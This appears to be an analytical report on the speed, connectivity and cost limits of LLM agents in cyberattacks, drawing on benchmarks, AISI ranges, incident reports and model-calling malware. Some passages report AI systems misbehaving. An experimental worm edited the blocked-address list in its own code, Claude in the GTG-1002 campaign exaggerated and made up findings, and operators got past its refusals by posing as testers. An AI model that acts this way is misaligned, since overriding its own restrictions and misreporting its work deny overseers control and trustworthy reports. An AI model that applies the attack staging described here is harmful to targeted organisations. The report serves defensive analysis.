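The best-known evidence that agents are too slow is *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, September 2025), which tested six systems on 14 practice machines, each with 8 to 22 subtasks. Three were single models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The other three, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, were scaffolds that run on GPT-4 and divide the work among several modules. People set the objectives and stepped in when a system got stuck.

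The subtasks fell into seven categories. GPT-4 completed all the reconnaissance and web attack subtasks, and 82% of those that involved gaining further access rights or moving between machines. Even the weakest systems had some success in six of the categories. In the seventh, man-in-the-middle attacks, all six systems scored 0%.

In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker sits between two machines and reads or changes the data they send each other. Here the task was to capture login details sent to a Telnet service. Telnet is an old system for logging in to another computer, and it sends passwords without encryption.

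Huang and colleagues say the models failed because they worked from text descriptions of the network, had no direct control over its traffic, and struggled to do several things at once and to respond within a second. However, most of the errors they describe look like poor judgement rather than slowness. The models tried to redirect traffic on networks whose fixed address tables prevented it, and to read encrypted traffic without a certificate that the other machine would trust. They sent code meant for web browsers to programs that weren't browsers. In simulated Telnet sessions, they overlooked the login prompt even when the password appeared in plain text.

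Capturing a password doesn't need a fast model either. A program can record the traffic continuously, and the model can read the recording a minute later. Changing a live exchange between machines is harder, because the reply has to arrive before the other machine times out.

It is also not entirely clear from the study what happened in the test. The list of tasks contains only the Telnet capture, but the errors come from several kinds of interception. The study also records zero user interactions with any of the six systems in this category, which is hard to reconcile with a series of failed attempts.

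Huang and colleagues themselves found some evidence against the result. They gave the three scaffolds a monitoring component, which checks the network for events and triggers a reaction when one occurs. They report that this resolved the interception failure and raised each scaffold's overall score by 5 percentage points. The underlying model was still GPT-4, so if the component worked, it did so without making the model faster.

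How well it worked is less clear. For the single models, the overall score is the average of the seven category scores, so raising interception from 0% to 100% would add about 14 points. By that measure, a gain of 5 points means success about a third of the time. But the scaffolds' overall scores don't match the averages of their categories, so this is only a rough estimate.

No later study seems to have repeated the interception task with a current model. *APT-Agent* (2026) used a similar practice machine and reported that its agent succeeded in 84% of attempts to exploit seven vulnerable services, against 19% for PentestGPT under matched conditions. However, exploiting a service that waits for the attacker is a different task from intercepting live traffic. The Zero Energy runs are slightly more relevant because, according to Help Net Security, the configuration error in that range let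 the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network. This suggests that current models can manipulate traffic at a low level when they have suitable tools. The 0% score is therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, although nobody has shown that they would pass.

### An intrusion in under ten hours

A real attack from 2026 shows how fast agents can be when the target doesn't require immediate responses. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware case the team investigated. The attacker used more than 50 known techniques in less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that human operators would normally need about two weeks.

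Unit 42 calls the breach autonomous, but a person set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. This person also got into the network, through a programming interface that the company had exposed to the internet. Agents then carried out the work, passed results to one another in text files and changed their plans as they went. The intrusion had five stages:

1. One agent mapped the company's internal services.
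2. Others searched its code repositories and found passwords and access tokens that programmers had left there.
3. The tokens opened the system in which the company kept its secrets, and that gave the attacker administrator rights.
4. The attacker misused the company's automated software-building process to obtain keys to its cloud accounts.
5. With those keys, the attacker ran further work on the company's own AI services, at the company's expense.

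The attacker failed at one step, planting backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems, because a rule blocked unapproved changes to those files.

Unit 42 gives the total time but not the time each stage took. It attributes the speed to shorter gaps between steps, because the agents read the raw output of their tools and moved on quickly. A human attacker also has to read that output, and needs sleep. Some of the work suited parallel agents, such as searching many repositories or setting up several separate ways back into the network. The stages happened in sequence, since the tokens led to the administrator rights and the cloud keys came later.

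The size of the speedup depends on what "two weeks" means. If it means fourteen full days, or 336 hours, the attack was at least 34 times faster. If it means ten eight-hour working days, or 80 hours, the attack was 8 times faster. Working hours are the fairer measure of the effort saved, but calendar time matters more to defenders, who lose the nights and weekends when a human intruder would have rested. Both figures depend on an estimate of how long humans would take, since no human team attacked the same company for comparison.

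Part of the account also comes from the attacker, who told negotiators that agents had executed every stage, according to SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network*. Someone demanding a ransom has reasons to exaggerate. Unit 42 found its own signs of agents, including parallel calls to several models and scripts that a model had very probably written, though it also sells protection against this kind of attack. Still, the main claim is only that the agents compressed weeks of intrusion work into a single day (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*).

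This case is consistent with the interception study, because none of the stages Unit 42 describes seems to have required an answer within a second. A stolen key, for example, still works a minute later unless someone has revoked it.

### What 1,300 tokens a second means

The Zero Energy runs give more exact totals. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Help Net Security reports medians of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens per run. Since 15.4 hours is 55,440 seconds, the average rate is

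73,100,000 / 55,440 ≈ 1,300 tokens per second

This figure may include input as well as the text the model writes, so it shouldn't be read as the model's writing speed. An agent's model reads much of the same text again on every turn. For example, a run might make 730 calls to the model, one every 76 seconds, each containing 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation. The input alone would come to 73 million tokens, or about 1,300 a second. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens per call, its writing speed averaged over the run would be only about 13 tokens a second. Parallel calls also raise the total, since ten calls that each process 130 tokens a second together process 1,300.

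The cost suggests that most of the tokens were input the model had already seen. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* puts the median run at about $168 at public prices, or about $2.30 per million tokens. Falcon Internet lists the older GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens of ordinary input and $50 per million of output, with a separate price for cached input. Assuming GPT-6.2 Astra has the same prices, $168 would buy 3.36 million output tokens if none of it were spent on input. Over 15.4 hours, that is at most about 61 output tokens a second across all calls.

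The median run length and median token count may also come from different runs, since AISI ran the model 12 times. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't necessarily give the speed of any actual run.

Engadget reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, or about 34% of the median time and 30% of the median cost for the same model and network. If cost is a fair measure of how much the model read and wrote, the slower runs took longer mainly because they involved more work, perhaps more dead ends, and not because the replies came more slowly. If the two models have similar prices, GPT-6 Astra fits the same pattern. Its medians were 42.6 hours and $429, which are 2.8 times the first model's median time and 2.6 times its median cost. These are only a few data points, but they agree with the earlier calculation that an agent can gain more from fewer mistakes than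 from faster answers.

### Human intruders and the people chasing them

Security firms time different parts of an intrusion. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, from the first access to lateral movement onto another system. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) measures how soon the group that broke in hands its access to a second group. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* gives the time to data theft, from Unit 42's review of more than 750 incidents. For defenders, the nearest figure is dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone detects it. Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business, reports this figure.

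| What the clock measures | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals: first access to a second machine | 29 minutes on average in 2025; fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Criminals: first access to hand-off | Median 22 seconds in 2025; over 8 hours in 2022 | Google Cloud |
| Attackers: time to data theft | 72 minutes in 2025; 285 minutes the year before | BusinessWorld |
| A person with agents: whole intrusion | Under 10 hours | Unit 42 |
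| GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy: start to administrator credential | Median 15.4 hours; fastest 5 hours 18 minutes | Help Net Security, Engadget |
| Defenders: time before they detect an intruder | Median 14 days in 2025; 11 days in the previous period | Mandiant |

Comparing the agents' longer times with the criminals' is unfair to the agents, because a breakout is a single move, often through a poorly protected network, while the Zero Energy runs were complete attacks on a hardened one. A breakout time for agents would allow a better comparison. The criminals' times also aren't purely human, since CrowdStrike says that attackers of all kinds used AI during 2025.

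The very short times probably come from preparation rather than quick thinking. Twenty-seven seconds is less than one turn in the example above, and a person couldn't study an unfamiliar network in that time either. Google Cloud explains the 22-second hand-off by noting that the first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred software during the initial break-in, which leaves nothing to arrange afterward. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. An agent can start prepared software as easily as a person can, so it could be this fast even if its replies are slow.

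Models can be much faster than people at work that is mostly reading and thinking. Digital Today reports that in an AISI test from April 2026, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to work out how a compiled program functioned. AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long. The test was one self-contained puzzle, and a real network would have added waits that neither could avoid.

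Defenders' speed is harder to measure. Mandiant's median of 14 days may be a poor guide to ordinary crime, because much of its rise came from long espionage cases and from North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs under false identities. The figure probably also leaves out most organisations that remove an intruder within an hour, because they have little reason to hire Mandiant. It covers only *D*, the time to notice an intrusion. A comparable current figure for *R*, the time from noticing the intruder to shutting it out, is hard to find.

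How much response time matters depends on how quickly a company detects intruders. If a company takes 14 days to notice an intruder, GPT-6 Astra could finish a 42.6-hour attack more than 12 days before then, and its reply time would not matter. If a company detects and removes intruders within an hour, even the fastest Zero Energy run would need to be 5.3 times faster to finish in time. By Amdahl's law, a model that replied instantly could achieve that only if replies took up more than 81% of the run. In Erdem's attacks, replies never took up more than about a third of the run, though they take up as much as 98% in some ordinary agents.

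### When delay is decisive

Response time can stop an agent outright when the opportunity closes before the model can answer and nobody could have written the right response in advance. Both conditions would hold for altering an unfamiliar conversation between two machines as it happens, but not for recording a password, searching code or using a stolen key. If the opportunity returns, as when someone logs in every morning, an agent that misses it once can prepare a program for the next time.

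Response time holds agents back against some defences but not others. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond*, which summarises reports by Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the NCSC, says that agents adapt to resistance "sometimes within minutes". That is fast enough to compete with a person who reads an alert, asks a colleague and then blocks an account. It is too slow against software that revokes every stolen credential at once, which Unit 42 advises companies to set up. The agent may still have another way in, but the stolen credentials will already have been revoked by the time its model reads the error message.

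Delay decides the outcome of the whole attack only when *T* is close to *D + R* and the model accounts for a large part of *T*. That share has not been measured for a strong current agent in a network with active defenders. Measuring it would require recording how much time each turn took for reading, writing, running the tool and waiting for the target, and when the agent reached each stage. Repeating the attack with deliberately slower replies would then show directly how much each extra second hinders the attacker.

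## Does the agent depend on connections it can lose?

An LLM agent attacking a network usually needs three connections. Its scaffold has to reach the model that makes the decisions (the model link) and the machines the agent has already captured (the control link). Those machines have to reach the next target (the target link). An attack can fail when any of these links breaks, but the victim can't always see or block all three.

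### When a link is slow, unreliable or cut

| Link | Slow | Intermittent | Cut | Defence that acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model link | Each turn takes slightly longer | The scaffold has to repeat requests, and a poor one gives up | The agent makes no new decisions | Egress filtering if the scaffold is inside the victim's network; otherwise only the provider can act |
| Control link | Commands still get through, but large thefts take much longer | The agent may not know whether a command ran | The agent loses the machine unless it has another way in | Egress filtering; isolation of the machine |
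| Target link | Scans and logins run into time limits | The agent has to wait for the target to reappear | The agent needs another route | Segmentation; isolation of the machine |

Egress filtering restricts which outside addresses the machines in a network may contact. Isolation disconnects a single machine, usually after an alert.

Slow connections barely slow an agent down because it exchanges mostly text. A request of 100,000 tokens is roughly 400 kilobytes, which takes about three seconds to send at one megabit per second. Stolen data is much larger, and copying 100 gigabytes at 10 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, which gives the defender time to notice.

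If the control link drops just after the agent sends a command, the agent may get no sign of whether the machine carried it out. Repeating a search does no harm, but repeating a login attempt could lock the account. A break in the model link is easier to handle because the scaffold still has the conversation and can resend the request. Some scaffolds still handle this badly, as Erdem's did when a provider was overloaded.

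Cutting a link doesn't necessarily stop what the agent has already started. A program that encrypts files can keep running after the agent loses access to its model. Isolating the machine keeps the program from reaching other computers, but the files on that machine remain at risk until someone stops the program.

### Running the agent inside or outside the victim's network

When attackers run the scaffold on their own computer, the model link never enters the victim's network, so the victim can't see or filter it. Only the provider can shut it off. The control link has to cross the victim's network boundary, where the victim can try to detect or block it.

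When malware calls a model, the scaffold runs on the victim's machine instead, so its requests to the model have to leave the victim's network. Google describes such malware as receiving commands from AI models rather than a traditional command-and-control server. Malware used for spying still has to send the stolen files somewhere, so it may depend on two outside connections instead of one.

Some attackers use the victim's access to a model. In the ransomware case that Unit 42 investigated, the attacker ran some of the work on the company's AI services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a smaller example, QUIETVAULT, which steals programmers' credentials and uses AI tools already installed on the infected machine to search for more secrets. Egress filtering may miss both because the company has approved the services. But the company can check its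 usage records and revoke its keys.

### Malware that calls a hosted model

In July 2025, Ukrainian government bodies received emails that appeared to come from a ministry official and had a malicious program attached. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, named the program LAMEHUG and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group (*UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector*, 2025). LAMEHUG sent prewritten requests to a Qwen model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. The model replied with commands for collecting information about the infected computer and copying documents. LAMEHUG ran these commands and sent the information and documents to the attackers.

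Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this malware PROMPTSTEAL, a name MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) also lists. It was the first malware Google had observed querying an LLM in live operations.

LAMEHUG was not a full LLM agent, because it sent the results of its commands to the attackers and never back to the model. It needed a connection to the model only long enough to get its commands, but without that connection it would have had nothing to run. The attackers could probably have written such simple commands in advance. An IBM advisory quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* suggests two possible reasons for using a model instead: it lets attackers change tactics during an intrusion without sending new malware, and it may make the malware harder to detect. LAMEHUG's requests were fixed, so it made little use of the ability to change tactics.

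Another program from 2025, PROMPTFLUX, would have needed its connection to a model for longer. Its author designed it to request new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini, hourly in one variant, so that antivirus software would not recognise it. The key that gave it access to Gemini was written into its code. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged the program experimental because its author had disabled the self-updating function and it showed no ability to compromise a network.

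When an agent depends on a hosted model, defenders can look for its traffic to the model and revoke its access. Splunk's *Analytics Story* on LAMEHUG notes that traffic to Hugging Face's API is abnormal in most company networks. Such traffic is easier to spot when few of a company's computers normally contact AI providers. If 10 of 5,000 computers do so regularly, an eleventh stands out, but if 3,000 do, the defender also needs to know which program made the request. BeyondMachines' *ESET reports AI-Powered ransomware called "PromptLock"* recommends an outbound firewall that stops unknown programs from reaching the internet.

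If copies of a program on many victims' machines all carry the same key, the provider can cut them all off at once by cancelling that key. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX. LAMEHUG probably used stolen keys, and cancelling a stolen key also interrupts its rightful owner's work.

Two successors that Google described in 2026 depend on hosted models in different ways. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes HONESTCUE, which requests the code for its second stage from Gemini. That stage downloads and starts further malware, and HONESTCUE can't run it if a filter blocks the request. Google suspected that one person or a small group was still testing HONESTCUE.

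PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones, is closer to an agent. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explains that the malware sends Gemini a goal and a description of the screen, and the model replies with taps and swipes for the malware to perform. Its operators can replace the Gemini key and the server addresses through the control link while the malware is running, so revoking one key may only interrupt it. If defenders also cut the control link, the operators can't deliver a new key that way. Google disabled the assets associated with PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing the malware in the Play store.

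These programs show what attackers are trying, but not how often companies encounter it. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reports that, of 405 malware samples collected with some connection to AI, only 12 were found on customers' machines. Those 12 mostly involved AI-assisted programming or AI-themed lures, and none seems to have called a model while running. But the customer data ended in June 2025, before CERT-UA reported LAMEHUG. The low count is evidence that such malware was rare among one vendor's customers in early 2025, but it is weak evidence about late 2026.

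### What a local model changes

An agent that uses a local model doesn't need a connection to a model provider. ESET (2025) found ransomware called PromptLock that uses OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. The model writes scripts that search through files, copy some of them out and encrypt them. No provider can revoke PromptLock's access to the model, and Notebookcheck points out that defenders have no traffic to an outside model service to track.

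ESET never saw PromptLock in an actual attack. PromptLock closely resembles a university prototype that Raz, Udeshi and colleagues built to study the threat. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), their paper on the prototype, reports that open models could produce working ransomware components and keep an attack going in a closed loop, without human involvement.

The machine running PromptLock needs access to Ollama and the model, and SecurityWeek considers the preconditions for an attack unlikely in typical networks. According to Notebookcheck's account of ESET's analysis, the attacker could instead keep the model on an outside server. But the malware would then depend on an outside connection again, which egress filtering could block.

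Running a model locally also takes a lot of memory. The weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training, need about

M = N × b / 8 bytes

where *N* is the number of parameters and *b* is the number of bits used to store each one. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which usually costs some quality. The Qwen model that LAMEHUG called has 32 billion parameters, so it would need 64 or 16 gigabytes. The text of a long attack takes up further memory.

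An ordinary office computer may have room for the smallest of these models, but will usually run it slowly without a suitable graphics processor (GPU). Moving the model is also conspicuous. Copying 14 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second takes about 19 minutes, while each of LAMEHUG's requests was only a sentence or two.

Xu and colleagues cite Hackphyr, a model with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on network security data. It ran on one GPU, matched GPT-4 on complex intrusion scenarios and did better than GPT-3.5-turbo. This suggests that specialised training can make up for size on the tasks it covers. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, so matching it is a much lower standard now.

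The experimental worm described in Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) is a better guide to small models in 2026. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge built this one around a free model that runs on a single GPU. They released it in an isolated test network of 33 machines with known weaknesses, in 15 runs of seven days each.

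On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. Most failures came from badly formed attack code rather than a poor strategy, and the worm made up for them by running many attempts in parallel. The researchers haven't named the model, so it is hard for others to compare it with Hackphyr. The test shows that a small model can spread through a vulnerable network in a week, but a network as well protected as Zero Energy could be much harder for it.

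The worm still has a model link, but it now lies inside the victim's network. Devices too small to run the model, such as sensors, send their requests to infected machines that have GPUs. Segmentation can therefore block the model link as well as the target link. If a sensor can't reach any machine with a GPU, the copy of the worm on that sensor has no model to use. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* lists micro-segmentation, which puts separate rules around individual machines or applications, among the suggested defences. A company with only a few GPU machines could also monitor them closely.

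One restriction on the worm's connections failed because the worm could edit it. According to Help Net Security, the worm found a list of blocked addresses in its own source code and rewrote the list without being told to. Anyone testing an agent should therefore also enforce such limits in network equipment that the agent can't change.

Despite these advantages, attackers did not seem to have moved to local models in large numbers by early 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers struggled to develop custom models and relied on mature ones such as Gemini. An underground service called Xanthorox advertised itself as "self-hosted" but ran on commercial products, including Gemini. More attackers may move to local models as open-weight models improve.

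### Is a disconnected network safe?

Whether disconnecting a network protects it from agents depends on how complete the disconnection is and where the model runs. A truly air-gapped network has no wired or wireless connection to any other network. Many networks that people call isolated are only segmented, meaning that a firewall blocks most traffic to them but lets some through, perhaps for software updates or remote maintenance.

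An agent running outside a truly air-gapped network can't operate inside it, because it has no control link. Malware that calls a hosted model might still get in on a removable drive, but it can't reach the model from there. PROMPTFLUX, for example, tries to copy itself to removable drives, so an employee could accidentally carry it across the gap. There it could run the code it arrived with but couldn't get new code from Gemini.

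Malware with a local model could keep making decisions behind an air gap if it found hardware able to run the model. Malware crossed air gaps long before LLMs existed. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that was not connected to the internet, and probably arrived on a removable drive. Its developers had to learn about the equipment beforehand and build the attack around it. A local model might let malware do some of this work after it arrives, though none of the programs described above has done so in a real air-gapped network.

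Slow hardware may not prevent this either if nobody is monitoring the network. Suppose an old computer has enough memory to run a model but generates only one token a second. A reply of 600 tokens would take 10 minutes, and the 80 turns in the earlier example would take more than 13 hours, plus the time spent reading input.

An air gap still limits the attacker, though it protects secrets better than equipment. Malware can encrypt or destroy data without an outside connection, but it needs some way to get stolen documents out. It also can't look up new information online. The Toronto worm read public security advisories to exploit several flaws disclosed after its model's training ended. Malware behind an air gap couldn't do that unless someone had brought the advisories in.

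A segmented network is less safe than a fully isolated one, because the agent may find a route that the rules allow. If a maintenance computer can reach both the internet and the factory network, an agent that captures it has a control link to the internet and a target link to the factory machines, even if those machines have no internet access of their own. Segmentation can still stop the attack if the crossing between the networks allows only a few kinds of message and none of them are useful to the agent. To know how isolated their network is, the owners need a list of every crossing, including those that open only during maintenance.

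AISI ran the Zero Energy range with the internet switched off, but the Astra models were hosted, so the testers must have kept a connection to the models open. The test therefore shows what an agent can do in a network without internet access when someone else maintains its connection to the model. An attacker trying to get into an air-gapped network would have to provide that connection or bring a local model.

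### Measuring success against connection quality

To judge how much connectivity limits agents, we would need to know how their success rate changes as each link gets worse. We can't infer this from a success rate measured over good connections, because an agent might keep succeeding until the link is almost unusable or might fail at the first interruption.

A simple model shows how much depends on recovery. If outages occur at random, *u* hours apart on average, and any outage ends the attack, an attack that takes *T* hours avoids them all with probability

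P = e^(−T/u)

How much outages limit an attack depends on whether the agent can resume afterwards. With an outage every 10 hours on average, if any outage ends the attack, one as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy, 15.4 hours, would finish 21% of the time. One as short as its fastest run, about 5.3 hours, would finish 59% of the time. If the agent can resume and loses only half an hour to each outage, the 15.4-hour attack takes about 16.2 hours and is no less likely to succeed, unless the delay gets it caught.

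An experiment could measure how much an agent depends on its connections by running it against the same network many times and degrading one link at a time, varying the delay, capacity, and frequency and length of outages. The testers should also cut the control link at different stages, because an agent that loses its only foothold is much worse off than one that has already captured five machines. If they recorded whether the agent resumed, started again or gave up, and whether its attempts to reconnect set off an alert, defenders could estimate what they gain by isolating a suspicious machine for ten minutes while someone investigates.

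## Do rate limits, blocked accounts and cost cap attacks?

The model's provider, the target and the cost of tokens limit an agent even when its connection is perfect. The provider may slow a customer down, refuse a request or close the account, and the target may stop accepting passwords after a few wrong guesses.

### Limits set by the provider and by the target

Providers can limit an attacker in four main ways. They can set quotas, which limit the rate of an account's requests or tokens. They can offer a model that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. They can run misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and replies for signs of harm. They can also ban the account.

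A rate limit mostly slows an attack. If an attack needs 100 million tokens and the provider allows 50,000 a minute, it takes at least 33 hours, however quickly the model answers. Blocking the account ends its access to the model completely, but the attacker can continue with another account or provider.

Limits set by the target apply to every attacker, whatever model they use. A login system may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a website may throttle requests by answering only a certain number in a given time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who copied about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform through an exposed search function. If each search had returned one record and the platform had allowed each user ten searches a minute, a single user would have needed nearly ten days to copy them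 all.

### A thousand agents and one account

Suppose a login system locks an account for 15 minutes after five wrong passwords, which allows about 20 guesses an hour. These numbers are invented, but they show why adding agents may not help. If *n* agents can each make *a* guesses an hour, and the target allows *c* guesses an hour on each of *A* accounts, the number of guesses per hour is

G = min(n × a, A × c)

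The target limits wrong password guesses per account, not per attacker. An agent that could make 120 guesses an hour against one account can therefore make only 20. A thousand such agents could make 120,000 without the limit, but with it they can make only 20 between them. At 480 guesses a day, trying 100,000 possible passwords would take 208 days.

An attacker can get around a provider's quota by using more accounts with the provider, but if the target allows only 20 password guesses an hour on its administrator's account, that limit holds however many agents are guessing. If any of a company's 2,000 accounts would do, however, the same lockout rule allows 40,000 guesses an hour in total, and running many agents helps again. Defenders therefore also need to count failed logins across the whole organisation. They can't just make the lockout very strict, because anyone could then lock employees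 out by guessing wrong on purpose.

A lockout also doesn't stop someone who already has the right password. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, and found that most of their intrusions began with compromised credentials. The NCSC recommends passkeys, or multi-factor authentication where passkeys aren't possible, according to Help Net Security. A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on the user's device, so there is no password to guess.

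### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to spy on organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) names the group GTG-1002 and says that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group's roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

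The group built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The scaffold divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate copies of Claude and combined the results. It worked on several targets at once and kept records so that it could resume an attack after an interruption. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing. Human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, when to use stolen credentials and which data to take.

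Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own, based on the speed, volume and pattern of its activity. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The estimate may be too high, because Anthropic couldn't see work the operators did without Claude.

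At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. This rate is compatible with the response times discussed earlier because many copies of Claude were working in parallel. Anthropic doesn't say what quotas applied to the accounts, but the quotas evidently allowed the group to work much faster than people could.

Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle may be smaller now that attackers have automated some of the checking. In one of the 2026 cases, the workflow tested whether each finding gave working access before adding it to a report.

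Refusals did not stop the campaign at first, because the operators claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defences and each small task looked legitimate on its own. The length and persistence of the activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers.

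By then some of the intrusions had already succeeded. There is also evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams, which could keep using it after Anthropic closed the accounts. Even after a ban cuts off an attacker's access to the model, the victim still has to remove the intruder from its network.

### What providers can and cannot see

A provider can see the requests an agent sends, the model's replies and any tool output that the scaffold returns to the model. It may notice an intrusion before the victim does, and it can compare activity across many accounts and targets. It can't see what the attacker does with another company's model, or what people and ordinary programs do without calling a model. Anthropic acknowledges that its report on GTG-1002 covers only the use of Claude.

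Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity. The figure includes only cases that Anthropic knew enough about to analyse in detail, so the full number is higher. Anthropic says automated safeguards and human investigators both helped find the accounts. Bans are therefore routine, but we can't tell from this figure what share of attackers Anthropic catches or how many return under another name.

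Stolen keys make the attacker harder to recognise, because the activity appears to come from the customer who owns the key. Anthropic reports that the hacker who copied the campaign platform's records ran a month-long operation entirely on stolen keys and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

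To stop such an attack, the provider or the key's owner first has to notice that someone else is using the key. That is easier for a company whose software makes a few hundred predictable requests a day than for one whose programmers run agents around the clock. Anthropic advises companies to protect these keys as carefully as the credentials for their live systems.

Providers seem to have had more success restricting their strongest models. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of accessing an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used its Fable or Mythos models among the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But it can report only the misuse it detected, and its cheaper models were enough for several large data thefts.

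### How results depend on the token budget

An agent with a larger token budget can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes, so test results depend on how many tokens the testers allow. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time a human expert would need. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

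AISI says that without the cap, the strongest models succeed so often that their time horizons can't be calculated. Finding a model's horizon requires tasks long enough for it to start failing, and the longest task in this set takes an expert about 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt even with the cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time with the cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

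AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. An attacker has no reason to stop at that limit. The tasks are also self-contained, so a model that succeeds on all of them can't necessarily complete every 12-hour attack on a real network.

AISI allows 40 times as many tokens, up to 100 million, in cyber ranges such as *The Last Ones*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses results from that range, explains that the scaffold supports such long runs by compacting the conversation. It replaces earlier text with a shorter version so the agent can continue after the full conversation has become too long for the model to read. With the larger budget, GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. AISI thinks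 even more tokens would probably improve the results.

The benefit of extra tokens shrinks as the budget grows. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the AI security company Irregular, found that success rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. If *p₀* is the success rate with a budget of *B₀*, and each doubling adds *k*, the success rate with a budget of *B* is

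p = p₀ + k × log₂(B/B₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since success can't exceed 100%, and older models gained less from larger budgets. An attacker therefore can't fully make up for a weak model by spending more on it.

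Many short runs could serve an attacker better than one long run, but only if a task that fails once can succeed on a later try. For the price of one run of 50 million tokens, the attacker could buy 25 runs of 2 million. If each short run had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the single long run. But the 5% is an average across tasks. If the model solved one task in twenty every time and never solved the others, repeating the short runs would gain nothing. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, which suggests that some problems need a long run.

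### What an attack costs

The research prototype RapidPen cost well under a dollar per run in 2025. More recent tests cost more per run because the agents work longer on harder targets. In the table below, the two rows after RapidPen come from the joint study by AISI and Irregular, and the last three come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

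| Test | Limit on each run | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| RapidPen: access to one machine | Not comparable | $0.30–$0.60 |
| AISI: separate cyber tasks | 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, always under $60 |
| Irregular: separate cyber tasks | 1,000 turns | From under $1 to about $20, and close to $100 for a few hard tasks |
| *The Last Ones*: Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | 100 million tokens | About $85 |
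| *The Last Ones*: GLM-5.2 | 100 million tokens | About $46 |
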